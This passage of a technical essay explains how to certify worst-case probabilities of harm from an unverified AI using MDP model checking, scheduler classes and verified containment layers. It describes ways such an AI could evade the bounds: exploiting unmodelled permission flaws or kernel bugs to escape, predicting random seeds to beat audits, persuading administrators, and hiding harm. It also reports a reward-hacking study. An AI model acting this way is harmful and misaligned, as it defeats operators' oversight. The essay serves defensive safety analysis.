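Hartmanns (2021), in *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic*, tested model checkers on a tiny model in which the probability of reaching the target is 0.5 + 10⁻¹⁸, so the requirement "at most 0.5" is false. PRISM and Storm both reported that it was true in their default settings, and Storm did so even with its option for sound algorithms. A third model checker, mcsta, gave the same wrong answer with interval iteration. PRISM's interval iteration gave the right answer at a requested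 precision of 10⁻¹¹ but the wrong one at 10⁻¹² or finer. The model has no loops, so every run ends within a few steps, and a calculation with a deadline can therefore go wrong in the same way.

An error of 10⁻¹⁸ will not matter to most operators, but repeated rounding is more worrying. Hartmanns gives the example of a Patriot missile battery in Saudi Arabia that failed to intercept a Scud missile in February 1991, and 28 people died. The battery had been calculating time with a rounded value of 0.1 for 100 hours, and by then its estimate of the Scud's position was off by more than half a kilometre.

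Rounding errors stay fairly small in backward induction because it only adds and multiplies nonnegative numbers. With standard 64-bit floating-point numbers, 1,000 steps and at most ten possible next states for each action, the computed probability is off by at most about one part in a trillion. An operator could allow a margin of that size.

Computing with exact fractions avoids rounding. PRISM and Storm both support this, and both gave the right answer to Hartmanns's example when using exact fractions. But the fractions can become very long. In the running example, the exact bound for 1,000 steps has a denominator of about 300 digits.

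For large models, it is better to round every transition probability, product and sum upwards. Each computed xᵢ(s) is then at least the true average of xᵢ₋₁ for every action, which is the third condition of the certificate. A single run of backward induction with this rounding therefore produces a valid certificate. The numbers also stay short, so a checker can verify each inequality quickly with exact fractions.

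Hartmanns notes that Java, C# and Python don't support upward rounding. He also notes that a common C compiler may reuse a result computed before the rounding direction changed, so he inspected the compiled code by hand. On one laptop, safe rounding roughly doubled the running time with older processor instructions and added almost nothing with newer ones that set the rounding direction for each operation.

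### Checking the software

Even a sound algorithm can be written down or implemented incorrectly. The published pseudocode of one "sound" algorithm, for example, contained an omission that mattered on one of 78 benchmark models. One way to guard against such errors is to prove the solver correct. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2025) does this for interval iteration using Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The proof extends from the definition of an MDP down to low-level code with directed rounding. Inside mcsta, the verified code was about as fast as the unverified versions on 49 benchmark problems, most with millions of states.

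The alternative is to leave the solver unverified and check its certificates. Chatterjee and colleagues proved their checker correct in Isabelle/HOL and modified Storm to produce certificates for it. Together, an exact method and a carefully rounded one solved and certified 396 of 447 benchmark problems. Interval iteration with default rounding produced many certificates that failed the check. The checks also exposed bugs in the new Storm code during development.

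Kohlen and colleagues compare the two approaches. With certificates, developers can keep improving the solver without redoing any proofs, and the checker is probably simpler to verify, but it has to read the entire model, which may limit its speed. For an unverified AI, certificates also let a supplier, an operator and a regulator each run their own checker on the same file, without having to trust the others' software.

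Certificates can also cover several requirements at once, as Baier, Chau and Klüppelholz (2024) show in *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-Objective Queries in Markov Decision Processes*. An operator could use one to confirm that some policy both completes a task with high probability and keeps the probability of harm low.

Neither approach yet verifies every step from the written model to the final probability. Kohlen and colleagues still rely on mcsta's unverified parser and preprocessing. Chatterjee and colleagues have not verified the step that translates a PRISM description into an MDP, or the code that writes and reads the files. A bug in the PRISM translation could drop one of the AI's actions, and the checker would then accept a valid certificate for the wrong MDP. Building the MDP with two independently written tools and comparing the results would catch many such bugs, but not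 a mistake in the description itself.

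## Does it matter whether the AI can remember or count steps?

An operator who computes Pmax by backward induction doesn't need to know what the AI can remember, because the result covers every scheduler, including those that use the whole history. But some tools consider only memoryless schedulers, whose choices depend on the current state alone. With a deadline, the worst memoryless scheduler can be less harmful than the worst scheduler overall, so a bound found this way can be too low.

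### Without a deadline

If harm counts whenever it happens, memoryless schedulers are enough. *Decisiveness for countable MDPs and insights for NPLCSs and POMDPs* states that in a finite MDP, some deterministic memoryless scheduler attains the maximum probability of ever reaching harm, and another attains the minimum. An AI in "normal" has unlimited steps ahead of it however many it has already taken, so its situation is the same on every visit and it gains nothing by choosing differently.

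In the running example, an AI that requests access whenever it is in "normal" and acts whenever it is in "elevated" eventually causes harm with probability 0.5, which is the maximum. Working in "normal" also keeps a probability of 0.5 achievable, since the AI can request access later, but an AI that works at every step never causes harm. The scheduler therefore has to choose an action that both preserves the maximum and makes progress towards harm.

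### With a deadline

With a deadline, two visits to the "normal" state differ because fewer steps remain at the second visit. The worst scheduler in the running example requests access while two or more steps remain and rushes on the last step, when it has no time left to use the access. Over three steps, it causes harm with probability 0.425.

A memoryless scheduler can't switch like this. It has three possible actions in "normal" and two in "elevated", so there are six deterministic memoryless schedulers. The most harmful of them always requests access and always acts, and it causes harm within three steps with probability 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375. If its first two requests fail, which happens with probability 0.25, it makes a third request that can't lead to harm within the three steps. The worst scheduler overall rushes at that point instead, which adds 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 to the probability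 of harm and accounts for the whole difference between the two schedulers.

Suppose the operator's threshold is 0.4. An analyst who tries all six memoryless schedulers finds no probability of harm above 0.375 and approves the system, although some AIs that the model covers would cause harm with probability 0.425.

Baier, Haverkort and colleagues (2004), in *Efficient Computation of Time-Bounded Reachability Probabilities in Uniform Continuous-Time Markov Decision Processes*, remark in passing that memoryless schedulers suffice for reaching a target within a given number of steps. The running example shows that this is false, but their results concern continuous time and don't depend on the remark.

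For a horizon of k ≥ 2 steps, the best memoryless scheduler reaches 0.5 − 0.5·2^−(k−1), and the worst case is 0.5 − 0.3·2^−(k−1). The gap is 0.2·2^−(k−1), which is 0.1 at two steps, 0.05 at three and about 0.0004 at ten. It shrinks because the last step matters only if every earlier request has failed.

| Scheduler | What its choice may depend on | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| memoryless, deterministic | current state | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.4990 |
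| memoryless, randomised | current state and chance | 0.25625 | 0.375 | 0.4990 |
| step-counting | current state and steps taken | 0.35 | 0.425 | 0.4994 |
| history-dependent | everything so far | 0.35 | 0.425 | 0.4994 |

### A step counter is enough

The last two rows of the table are the same in every finite MDP and for every horizon, because backward induction produces a worst-case scheduler that uses only the current state and the number of steps left. The horizon is fixed, so an AI that knows how many steps it has taken also knows how many are left.

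Unfolding the deadline into the state, so that each state records how many steps remain, leads to the same conclusion. Some worst-case scheduler for the unfolded model is memoryless because the deadline is already part of the state. In the original model, that scheduler counts steps and chooses each action from the current state and the number of steps left.

Whether an AI counts as memoryless depends on what the analyst includes in the state. A neural network with no memory can act as a step-counting scheduler if one of its inputs is a timestamp, and a language-model agent can count the entries in its transcript. An AI that requests access twice and then rushes has a 0.425 chance of causing harm within three steps, even if it has no information about the deadline.

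The result relies on harm being a set of states. Suppose harm instead means that the AI reads a secret and later sends an email. The worst scheduler may then need to remember whether it has read the secret, which a step counter doesn't record. Including whether the secret has been read in the state removes this need.

### When randomising helps

A step-counting scheduler never gains by randomising, because a random choice only averages the actions' values.

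Without a counter, randomising can help. Take a horizon of two steps. An AI that always requests access and then acts causes harm with probability 0.25, and one that always rushes does so with probability 0.2. Now suppose that whenever the AI is in "normal", it rushes with probability r and otherwise requests access. Its probability of causing harm is

0.2r + (1 − r)(0.25 + 0.5 × 0.2r) = 0.25 + 0.05r − 0.1r².

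This is largest at r = 0.25, where it equals 0.25625. Randomising only partly makes up for not being able to count steps, because the AI sometimes requests access first and rushes second, which is the right order. A step-counting scheduler uses this order every time and reaches 0.35.

The same kind of mixing no longer helps at three steps, because the probability is then 0.375 − 0.15r − 0.075r² + 0.05r³, which keeps falling as r rises from 0 to 1.

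If a state has infinitely many actions, there may be no worst scheduler, but a step-counting scheduler can still get arbitrarily close to the supremum. At each step it picks an action whose value is within ε/k of the highest possible, so over k steps the losses add up to at most ε. The certificate is unaffected because it needs only an upper bound. For the minimum without a deadline, *Decisiveness for countable MDPs and insights for NPLCSs and POMDPs* notes that a scheduler may need memory even to get close when there are infinitely many actions.

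### How much memory the worst case takes

Counting to k takes about log₂ k bits, so 25 bits are enough for a year of one-second steps. *Strategy complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision processes and simple stochastic games* (Chatterjee and Ibsen-Jensen, 2012) studies how much memory a scheduler needs to come within ε of the maximum.

One example is a small MDP with a single choice. The AI starts in a waiting state, and at each step a fair coin decides whether it moves on to the choice. It can then start a slow attack, which takes three steps and always succeeds, or a quick one, which takes two steps and succeeds half the time. With three or more steps left, the slow attack is more likely to succeed, but with exactly two left, only the quick one can. The state looks the same in both cases, so the AI has to track how many steps are left to choose the better attack.

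Arriving with exactly two steps left becomes less likely as the horizon grows, so ignoring the clock makes little difference over a long one. But if ε is 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, and the horizon is 19 steps, Chatterjee and Ibsen-Jensen's proof shows that a scheduler needs at least 18 different memory values, which fit in five bits. In general, this example requires about log₂ log₂(1/ε) bits.

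They also prove an upper bound. For a model with n states, log log(1/ε) + n + 1 bits are enough at any horizon. (In their models, every state is either a choice between two options or a fair coin toss, so n can be larger than in an ordinary MDP description.) The proof considers long and short horizons separately:

- If the horizon is at least 2·2ⁿ·log(1/ε) steps, the deadline hardly matters, and a scheduler that is optimal without a deadline comes within ε of the maximum. That scheduler can be memoryless.
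- If the horizon is shorter, an ordinary step counter fits in log log(1/ε) + n + 1 bits.

With 20 states and an ε of one in a million, the dividing line is about 42 million steps, and the bound is a little over 25 bits.

The n in this bound can't be removed, as another of their examples shows. The AI must first wait for i tails in a row. It can then gamble at once, with a 0.5 chance of success, or wait for a second run of i tails, after which it succeeds for certain. Waiting is better only if enough tosses remain. With i = 20, a run takes about two million tosses on average, so the time left can matter over millions of steps in a model with only 44 states. Chatterjee and Ibsen-Jensen prove that, for some fixed ε, the number of bits needed in this family grows in proportion to the number of states. So the memoryless gap, which nearly vanishes within ten steps in the running example, can last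 longer in other models.

Optimal schedulers can also follow very long cycles. In one component, the best choice depends on whether the number of remaining steps has remainder 1 when divided by a prime p. Combining components for different primes produces a pattern that repeats only after the product of those primes. With the first ten primes, the model has 258 states and the pattern takes about 6.5 billion steps to repeat. In general, the period for a model with n states can be as long as 2^(c√(n log n)) for some constant c.

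These long cycles matter little for safety because the two choices in a component have almost equal values when many steps are left. The memory bounds are more relevant. Since a few dozen bits fit in one line of a notes file, the bounds rule out the argument that an AI is safe because it can remember very little.

### Finding the worst memoryless scheduler

Sometimes an operator knows that the AI has no memory and no clock. The maximum over memoryless schedulers is then a valid bound, and tighter than Pmax. In the running example, it would let the operator keep the threshold of 0.4, but this maximum is hard to compute.

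Without the restriction, backward induction solves the problem in polynomial time unless the horizon is extremely long. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* proves that the unrestricted problem is P-complete, so using many processors probably can't make solving it dramatically faster.

*On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games* (2025) proves that deciding whether some deterministic memoryless policy earns *exactly* a given total reward within a horizon is NP-complete. A polynomial-time method for this problem would therefore give one for thousands of other problems for which none is known. The proof uses the Hamiltonian path problem, which is to decide whether some route through a network visits every point exactly once.

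A construction similar to the one for an exact total reward works for the maximum probability of harm. Each state is a point in a network with n points, including a start and a finish. At every point except the finish, each outgoing link is an action that causes harm with probability 0.1 and otherwise moves the AI along the link. At the finish, the only action causes harm with probability 0.5 and otherwise ends the run. The horizon is n steps.

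The most harmful plan is to take n − 1 steps through the network, adding a little risk each time, and reach the finish with one step left. Its probability of harm is 1 − 0.5 × 0.9^(n−1). A step-counting scheduler may be able to do this by circling until it is time to leave. A deterministic memoryless scheduler that returns to a point will repeat the same circle forever, so it can follow the plan only if its n − 1 steps never repeat a point and so visit all n points exactly once.

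A fast method for finding the worst memoryless scheduler would therefore solve the Hamiltonian path problem. Checking a proposed scheduler is easy because fixing the scheduler leaves only a Markov chain to analyse. Deciding whether a deterministic memoryless scheduler can reach a given probability of harm is thus NP-complete when the horizon is at most polynomial in the size of the model. Allowing randomised memoryless schedulers doesn't make the problem easier, because to reach the same value they must never risk arriving early or late, and any chance of going round a cycle creates that risk.

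Finding the worst case gets harder here because the restriction hides the time, which the best choice depends on. Hiding part of the state has a similar effect. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) shows that even approximating the best memoryless policy is then NP-hard. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2026) shows that optimising step-counting policies is NP-complete in every class of model it studies except ordinary MDPs, where the policy can see the whole state.

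For most operators, then, it is better to assume that the AI can count. The calculation is much easier and the bound is safe, though it may be somewhat too high for an AI that can't. In the running example, it is 0.05 too high at three steps.

### Sampling schedulers

Some models have too many states for backward induction. For these, Legay, Sedwards and Traonouez (2013) sample schedulers at random in *Scalable Verification of Markov Decision Processes*. Earlier methods of this kind were limited to memoryless schedulers, partly because storing a history-dependent one requires an enormous table of choices. Legay and colleagues avoid storing the table by representing each scheduler as a single integer.

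At each step, their program computes a hash of the integer and the sequence of states so far. A hash is a scrambled number that is always the same for the same inputs. The program uses it as the starting point of a random-number generator, which picks the action. The same integer and history always lead to the same action, so the program can simulate one scheduler many times and estimate its probability of harm. It repeats this for other integers and keeps the highest estimate.

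Testing more schedulers makes it more likely that at least one estimate is far off by chance, so each scheduler needs more simulations. To be 99% confident that every estimate is within 0.01 of its scheduler's true probability, the program needs 26,492 simulations if it tests one scheduler, or 67,937 per scheduler if it tests 4,000. The number per scheduler grows only with the logarithm of the number of schedulers.

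This can work on very large models. For a model with about 5 × 10¹⁶ states, Legay and colleagues estimated two minimum probabilities as 0.496 and 0.745, where the true values were 0.5 and 0.75. The calculation took a few tens of minutes on a laptop.

A sampled scheduler with a high probability of harm is strong evidence against a certificate. If its estimated probability is 0.425, give or take 0.01, Pmax is almost certainly above 0.4. In the running example at three steps, about one sampled scheduler in 108 is the worst possible, so a few hundred samples will probably include it. At ten steps, only one in 30 million is the worst possible, but at least one in 216 has a probability of harm of 0.4375 or more, which is fairly close to the maximum of 0.4994.

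Finding no such scheduler proves much less. The 99% confidence covers only the schedulers that the program sampled. Legay and colleagues point out that it is easy to build examples in which the schedulers of interest are "vanishingly rare". Suppose that harm requires one particular action out of ten on each of 12 steps. An AI that has learned those actions would take them every time, but only one sampled scheduler in a trillion would, so 4,000 samples would have about a four-in-a-billion chance of including one.

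D'Argenio, Legay and colleagues (2014) made the search more efficient in *Smart Sampling for Lightweight Verification of Markov Decision Processes*. Their program uses part of its simulation budget to roughly identify promising schedulers, then repeatedly drops the worse half and tests the rest more thoroughly. For a wireless protocol, this took less than 1/200 of the simulations that the simpler method had used. But for a different algorithm, the estimates missed the true values by more than the stated margin of error. The researchers note that a search can fail even when the scheduler it is looking for exists. They left open how to measure confidence that the best scheduler found is close to optimal.

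Sampling is therefore a form of testing. It can save an operator from trying to certify a system that will fail, but it can't provide the certificate.

### A policy that uses the calendar

The worst scheduler in the running example changes its behaviour at the deadline because that causes the most harm. Ordinary training can also unintentionally produce a policy that behaves differently near a deadline. In *COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) trained a neural network to maintain three bridges over 20 years. Each year, the network chose whether to leave each bridge alone, make minor or major repairs, or replace it, with a budget that renewed every four years. The reward was higher for cheaper maintenance, as long as no bridge failed.

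The network had no memory, but its inputs included the year, the condition of the bridges and the remaining budget. Because the year was part of the model's state, the network could take the deadline into account as a step-counting scheduler does. On average, the year influenced the network's choices more than any other input.

Gross built the Markov chain that the policy induces and found that the probability of a bridge failing within 20 years was 3.55%. The minimum over all policies was 0. Gross then altered the year given to the network so that it always fell in years 16 to 19, the last budget period. The failure probability rose to 7.5%, although nothing else about the bridges or the budget had changed.

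Gross interprets this as reward hacking, earning reward in a way the designer didn't want. A bridge failure after year 20 doesn't reduce the policy's reward, so near the end the policy can save money by letting the bridges deteriorate. This is another example of harm just after the deadline, because the 3.55% doesn't include any failures that the neglect causes in year 21 or later.

The evidence is only suggestive, because Gross trained one network with one random seed and the deterioration probabilities are artificial. The test also included combinations that the network had rarely or never seen in training, such as nearly new bridges in year 16. Some of the increase may come from errors on these unfamiliar cases rather than from a learned habit of cutting costs at the end. Either way, the policy's behaviour depended heavily on the year, so an analyst who left the year out of the model would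 have missed an important effect.

### Continuous time

In continuous time, each step takes a random amount of time and the deadline is a time rather than a number of steps, so counting steps no longer tells the AI how much time is left. Baier and colleagues give an example with a deadline of 0.5 time units, in which the two relevant memoryless schedulers reach the target with probabilities 0.3935 and 0.3996, while one that switches actions after the first step reaches it with probability 0.4152. A scheduler that can see a clock may do even better. In their second example, one action is better when less than about 1.26 time units remain and another is better when more remain. The AI has always taken exactly one step when it has to choose, so a step counter doesn't help. *Optimal Schedulers for Time-Bounded Reachability in CTMDPs* (Rabe, 2009) shows that adding the elapsed time to the state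 makes the rest of the history irrelevant, as adding a step counter does in an ordinary MDP. If the AI can read a clock, a bound for a continuous-time model must also cover schedulers that can read one, or it may be too low.

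## What must a model contain for the bound to cover a real AI system?

An AI that can read a clock missing from the model is one case of a wider problem, which is that the AI's policy may not be one of the model's schedulers. Apart from the accuracy of the transition probabilities, four conditions have to hold for a certificate to apply:

1. Every effect the AI can have results from some action in the model.
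2. Every harmful outcome carries the harm label.
3. The AI can't foresee chance events.
4. One model step covers at most one real action.

If one of them fails, the calculation does not reveal it. The model checker still returns 0.425 for the running example, and the certificate checker still accepts the certificate, because both programs work only from the model.

### Missing actions

Suppose the AI in the running example can also exploit a flaw in the permission system that takes it straight from "normal" to "elevated". The analyst doesn't know about the flaw, so the table has no such action. An AI that exploits the flaw and then acts causes harm with probability 0.5, which is above the operator's threshold of 0.45.

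Even developers don't anticipate everything their systems do. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions that Claude models took on real websites, with minimal real-world impact.

A model can also include an action but omit some of its effects, such as what people do after reading a message the system sends. If an administrator might grant access because of a persuasive email, the model needs a transition in which sending the email leads to the "elevated" state.

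The model must count doing nothing as an action if it can lead to harm. For example, an AI that controls a pump can cause a flood by failing to switch it off. In *Confluence Reduction for Probabilistic Systems (extended version)* (2010), a scheduler may choose no transition, but the run then ends. A real pump keeps running, so the model needs an explicit "wait" action whose consequences include rising water.

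Making the list of actions complete while still getting a useful bound is hard, and usually means limiting what the AI can do. An analyst can complete any list by adding an action called "anything else" that always leads to harm, but then Pmax is 1 and the bound is useless. Moon and Varshney point out that a narrow interface supports a strong guarantee. If the interface includes a general command line, the guarantee is only as good as what someone can prove about the command line.

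### Unlabelled harm

In the running example, the model counts a run as harmless if rushing leads to "off". Suppose that in a quarter of those runs the AI has deleted a customer's data and nobody has noticed. Rushing then causes harm with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4, and the worst-case probability of harm over three steps rises from 0.425 to 0.475.

Labelling "off" as harm would make the bound valid again, but would also raise it to 1, since rushing always leads either to "off" or to the state already labelled as harm. Because a model can only distinguish outcomes that have different states, the analyst has to split "off" into a state with the data loss and a state without it, and label only the first as harm.

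Some harms are hard to label. Dalrymple and colleagues consider the requirement that an AI never takes an action that may cause a human to be harmed. To state it formally, an analyst must define harm and causation, neither of which is easy. They suggest that an analyst can sometimes define harm for one specific context instead, or use several specifications at once.

A label can also be present and have no effect. Moon and Varshney had language models write formal specifications for AI agents, then checked the specifications in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. One agent was supposed to read only documents on an approved list. The template for the safety rules had a record of tool calls and a list of approved tools, but nothing for documents. When the language model could see the agent's code, it left the record of tool calls empty because the template didn't fit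 the agent. With no calls recorded, the rule that every recorded tool call must be on the approved list was automatically true, and no rule limited which documents the agent could read. The specification still passed the proof checker and three other tests meant to catch bad specifications.

When the language model could not see the code, it represented documents with the record of tool calls, so the rule did restrict the documents. This was partly luck, because hiding the code was meant to prevent a different mistake, writing specifications that merely describe what the program already does.

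In an MDP, the equivalent mistake is to put the harm label only on states that no run can reach. Pmax is then 0, which makes the system look safe. An analyst can test for this by removing the safeguards from the model and checking whether Pmax rises.

### Predicting the coin

An AI bets on heads or tails before a fair coin toss, and winning the bet counts as harm. (In a more realistic version, the AI steals from one of two accounts before a random audit checks one of them.) In the MDP, either bet leads to harm with probability 1/2, so Pmax is 1/2.

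Now suppose the coin is a computer program and the AI knows its *seed*, the number from which the program calculates all its "random" results. The AI works out how the coin will fall, bets accordingly and wins every time, so it causes harm with probability 1.

This AI isn't a scheduler of the MDP, even if schedulers can use memory and randomise, because a scheduler can use only the history so far, which doesn't yet include the coin's result. Researchers who study randomised algorithms similarly distinguish an opponent who sees past random results from one who also knows future ones. Randomising gives an algorithm no protection against the second.

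The worst-case probability of reaching a target can depend on what the scheduler knows. *A Hierarchy of Scheduler Classes for Stochastic Automata* (D'Argenio, Gerhold and colleagues, 2017) describes a model with two timers, each of which expires at a random time between 0 and 1. The scheduler picks a timer after both have started, and it reaches the target if that timer expires first. In the classic definition, the state includes the expiry times, so the scheduler can always pick correctly and succeeds with probability 1. Without that information, it succeeds with probability 1/2. *Schedulers are no Prophets* (Hartmanns, Hermanns and Krčál, 2016) treats such foresight as a flaw that makes verification results too pessimistic, and defines a class of schedulers that can't have it. Excluding foresight is sensible for most systems, but if an AI can predict the timers, the pessimistic result is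 the correct one.

Transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, can learn to predict some pseudorandom number generators from their earlier outputs. *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (2025) shows this for a simple type of generator. Tao and Barkeshli (2025), in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, extend the result to a more complicated and widely used family, including tasks beyond the published classical attacks.

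Both studies trained networks specifically for prediction, and the generators in the second were small, with a modulus (roughly, the number of internal states) of up to 2²². Tao and Barkeshli also found that the number of outputs the network needs grows with the square root of the modulus. If that trend continued, a generator with a modulus of 2¹²⁸ would require around 2⁶⁴ outputs, more than any AI will observe. Cryptographic generators are even harder to predict. A seed in a log file that the AI can read is probably a more serious threat than prediction. An operator can deal with both threats by drawing the random number from a source the AI can't read or influence, and only after the AI has committed to its action.

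Foresight can greatly increase the probability of harm in the running example. Suppose the AI knows a seed that fixes in advance how each action would turn out at each step. It then has five routes to harm within three steps. It can rush at any of the three steps, with probability 0.2 of success each time. It can also request access at the first or second step and act at the next, with probability 0.25 of success each time. All five routes fail with probability 0.8³ × 0.75² = 0.288. Otherwise the AI can pick one that works, so it causes harm with probability 0.712.

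Ordinary information that the model has averaged away can have the same effect as a seed. Suppose the AI gets a new task at every step, one task in five is fragile, and rushing always causes harm if the task is fragile and never does otherwise. The analyst correctly records a 0.2 chance of harm from rushing. But if the AI can see which tasks are fragile, it can rush only those and request access the rest of the time. Over three steps, its worst-case probability of harm is then 0.592.

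The analyst can fix this by having the model draw the type of task *before* the AI chooses, and including the type in the state. Backward induction then gives 0.592. The original calculation averages over chance for each action and then takes the largest average. If the AI sees the task type first, the calculation must take the largest value for each type and then average those values, which never gives a smaller answer than the original calculation.

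### Two actions in one step

A horizon of three steps means three actions only if the AI acts once per step. If it can act twice per step, k = 3 allows six actions, and the worst case rises from 0.425 to 0.5 − 0.3 × 2⁻⁵, or about 0.491.

An AI can easily take more than one action in a model step when the step stands for a period of time, such as a minute. An agent may also send several tool calls in one message, or write a script that performs a thousand operations and run it with a single command. If something outside the AI limits it to m actions per step, the analyst can calculate the bound for mk steps instead of k. If nothing does, the operator needs a bound without a deadline, which is 0.5 in the running example.

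Overestimating the number of steps is safe because extra steps can't lower the maximum probability of harm. The bound therefore still covers an AI that acts less often than the model allows, provided that nothing else in the system moves faster than the model's steps.

To cover a second copy of the AI, a model has to include the state of both copies, not just a longer horizon. If the second copy has its own task and permissions, each copy can cause harm within three steps with probability 0.425, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.575² ≈ 0.669. This is higher than even the bound without a deadline, because that bound is for one run of one AI.

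### When the model's bound carries over

Real systems have far more detail than any model, so a single model state usually stands for many real ones. For example, a state called "normal" might stand for every situation in which the AI has ordinary permissions, whatever its files contain. The model's bound still holds for the real system if the model can match everything that system does.

Suppose, for the moment, that the real system is itself a huge MDP. Let f(r) be the model state that stands for real state r. Write δ′ for the real transition probabilities and V′ᵢ(r) for the real worst-case probability of harm within i steps. Three requirements are enough:

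- f takes the real initial state to the model's initial state;
- if r is a harm state, so is f(r);
- for every real action b available in r, there is a model action a available in f(r) with the same probability of leading to each model state s′, where the real probability is the sum of δ′(r, b)(r′) over all the real states r′ that s′ stands for.

The claim is that V′ᵢ(r) ≤ Vᵢ(f(r)) for every r and i. With no steps left, this follows from the second requirement. If f(r) is a harm state, the right-hand side is 1 and there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, suppose that the claim holds for i − 1, let b be the most dangerous real action in r, and let a be the model action that matches it. Then

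V′ᵢ(r) = Σᵣ′ δ′(r, b)(r′) · V′ᵢ₋₁(r′)
≤ Σᵣ′ δ′(r, b)(r′) · Vᵢ₋₁(f(r′))
= Σₛ′ δ(f(r), a)(s′) · Vᵢ₋₁(s′)
≤ Vᵢ(f(r)).

The first inequality uses the claim for i − 1. The equality groups the real states that share a model state, and the last line holds because Vᵢ is the maximum over all model actions. For the initial state, this means Pmax of the real system is at most Pmax of the model.

The AI may base its choices on details that are not in the model, such as the contents of a file. It can then make different choices in the same model state, as can a scheduler that randomises or uses history.

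The bound also covers a real action that behaves like a random mixture of model actions, because a mixture is never more dangerous than the most dangerous action in it. Suppose real requests for access succeed with probability 0.4, compared with 0.5 in the model. This has the same effect as requesting access in the model with probability 0.8 and working with probability 0.2, so the bound still holds. If real requests succeed with probability 0.6, no mixture matches them, and the bound may be too low.

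This relation is called *probabilistic simulation*, and the model is said to simulate the real system. Chadha and Viswanathan (2008), in *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes*, use a more flexible version in which one real state can correspond to several model states. They prove that if the model satisfies a safety requirement in PCTL, so does any system it simulates, and they credit the case of simple reachability to Jonsson and Larsen in 1991. A model may still fail a threshold that the real system meets, because the model may allow behaviour the real system doesn't have.

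Each of the earlier failures breaks one of the three requirements. The exploit has no matching action in the model. The real state with the deleted data is a harm state, but the model represents it as "off". With the seed in the real state, betting on heads wins with probability 0 or 1, and no model action gives either probability. Two requests in one step reach "elevated" with probability 0.75, a higher probability than any single model action gives.

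An unverified AI chooses its actions in the real system, so a worst-case certificate needs a model with a counterpart for every action the AI could take. Designing a controller requires the converse, that every action in the model has a real counterpart, because the designer chooses actions in the model. *Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2025) uses a related condition to transfer guarantees from a finite model to a physical system. A model that is good enough for designing a safe controller may therefore leave out real actions that a worst-case certificate must cover.

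A proof of simulation also needs a mathematical description of the real system, and nobody has one for most of the world. Software is the main exception, because its code can serve as the description.

### Containment verification

Moon and Varshney prove a match of this kind for PocketFlow, a small agent framework. They call the AI an unconstrained *oracle* because it may return any action of the permitted type. The type defines the kinds of action the software layer accepts, such as reading a file or calling a tool, and the arguments each one takes.

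Their theorem compares an abstract specification with a detailed model of the layer. Both receive the same actions from the AI, and each step produces a *boundary event*, such as reading a file or doing nothing because the layer rejected the action. The theorem has two premises. First, the specification never breaks its safety rules, whatever sequence of actions it receives. Second, the detailed model *refines* the specification, which means that:

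- the two start in corresponding states;
- for every step of the detailed model, the specification has a step with the same action, a corresponding event and a corresponding next state;
- if the specification's step obeys its rules, the matching step of the detailed model obeys its own.

The detailed model therefore never violates its rules, whatever the AI does. To prove this, we feed the actions from any run of the detailed model into the specification one at a time. By the second premise, each step of the run has a matching step in the specification. By the first, that matching step satisfies the rules, so the original step does too.

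"For every sequence of actions" is the non-probabilistic form of "for every scheduler". The theorem also covers an AI that randomises, because each of its runs follows some sequence of actions. A bound such as 0.425 can't be proved one run at a time, because some runs end in harm and the bound is on their total probability.

An AI's foresight also doesn't weaken the bound if the model has no probabilities. The model treats a coin flip as another open choice, so the proof already has to cover the run in which the AI wins every bet. The number of actions the AI takes doesn't matter either, because the rules hold at every step. The bound may not cover actions that overlap in time, because the detailed model doesn't include concurrency.

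PocketFlow's interface has four kinds of action. The layer permits reading only inside a chosen folder, calling only approved tools, and continuing only up to a maximum number of steps. Dafny checked the proofs for each path through the software in at most 2.5 seconds, then translated the verified code into Python.

The result for the running software depends on the assumption that every external effect available to the AI passes through the typed interface and appears in the model as a boundary event. Moon and Varshney call this assumption *effect exclusivity*, and Dafny doesn't prove it. If the AI can open a network connection directly from Python, the theorem doesn't cover that connection.

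Effect exclusivity belongs to the *trusted base*, the things that must be right for the guarantee to hold but that the proof doesn't establish. The trusted base also includes the safety rules themselves, the definition of which states and events correspond, the code that turns the AI's raw output into typed actions, and Dafny's verifier and compiler. The AI, its training and its prompts are outside the trusted base.

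### Is the guarantee independent of alignment?

Moon and Varshney describe their guarantee as independent of alignment. This is true of the theorem, because its premises, like those of a worst-case certificate, include nothing about the AI's goals or abilities.

Whether effect exclusivity holds on a given computer doesn't depend on which AI is running there. If it fails on a deployed system, though, the consequences do depend on the AI. Moon and Varshney mention Copy Fail, a Linux flaw that let a program gain privileges it shouldn't have. It was disclosed in April 2026, after existing for nearly a decade. An AI that is only trying to finish its task could run on such a machine for years without incident. An AI that is looking for a way out might find the flaw, and a more capable one is more likely to.

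They argue that gaps between the specification and the running software don't grow as models improve, and that engineers can audit and fix them. Both points seem right, and they are an advantage over methods that depend on understanding the AI. But a more capable AI is more likely to find an existing gap. They recommend putting a sandbox, which restricts the whole program from outside, underneath the verified layer.

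Alignment also matters for anything the rules permit. The PocketFlow rules restrict which tools the AI may call, but the AI can still use an approved email tool to send a fraudulent email. Moon and Varshney exclude deception and manipulation, which depend on what a message means, and leave them to other methods. A worst-case certificate can include such harms only if its model has states for them and defensible probabilities that people are deceived.

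A guarantee can also depend on trusting an AI if an AI wrote the specification. Language models wrote the PocketFlow specifications and proofs. The proofs don't have to be taken on trust, because Dafny rejects a bad proof whoever wrote it. But Dafny can't check whether a specification expresses what people wanted, as the agent with the unrestricted documents showed. An MDP has the same problem, so if the AI under examination helped to write it, somebody else has to look for any actions the AI left out.

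## Does the bound survive errors in the model's probabilities?

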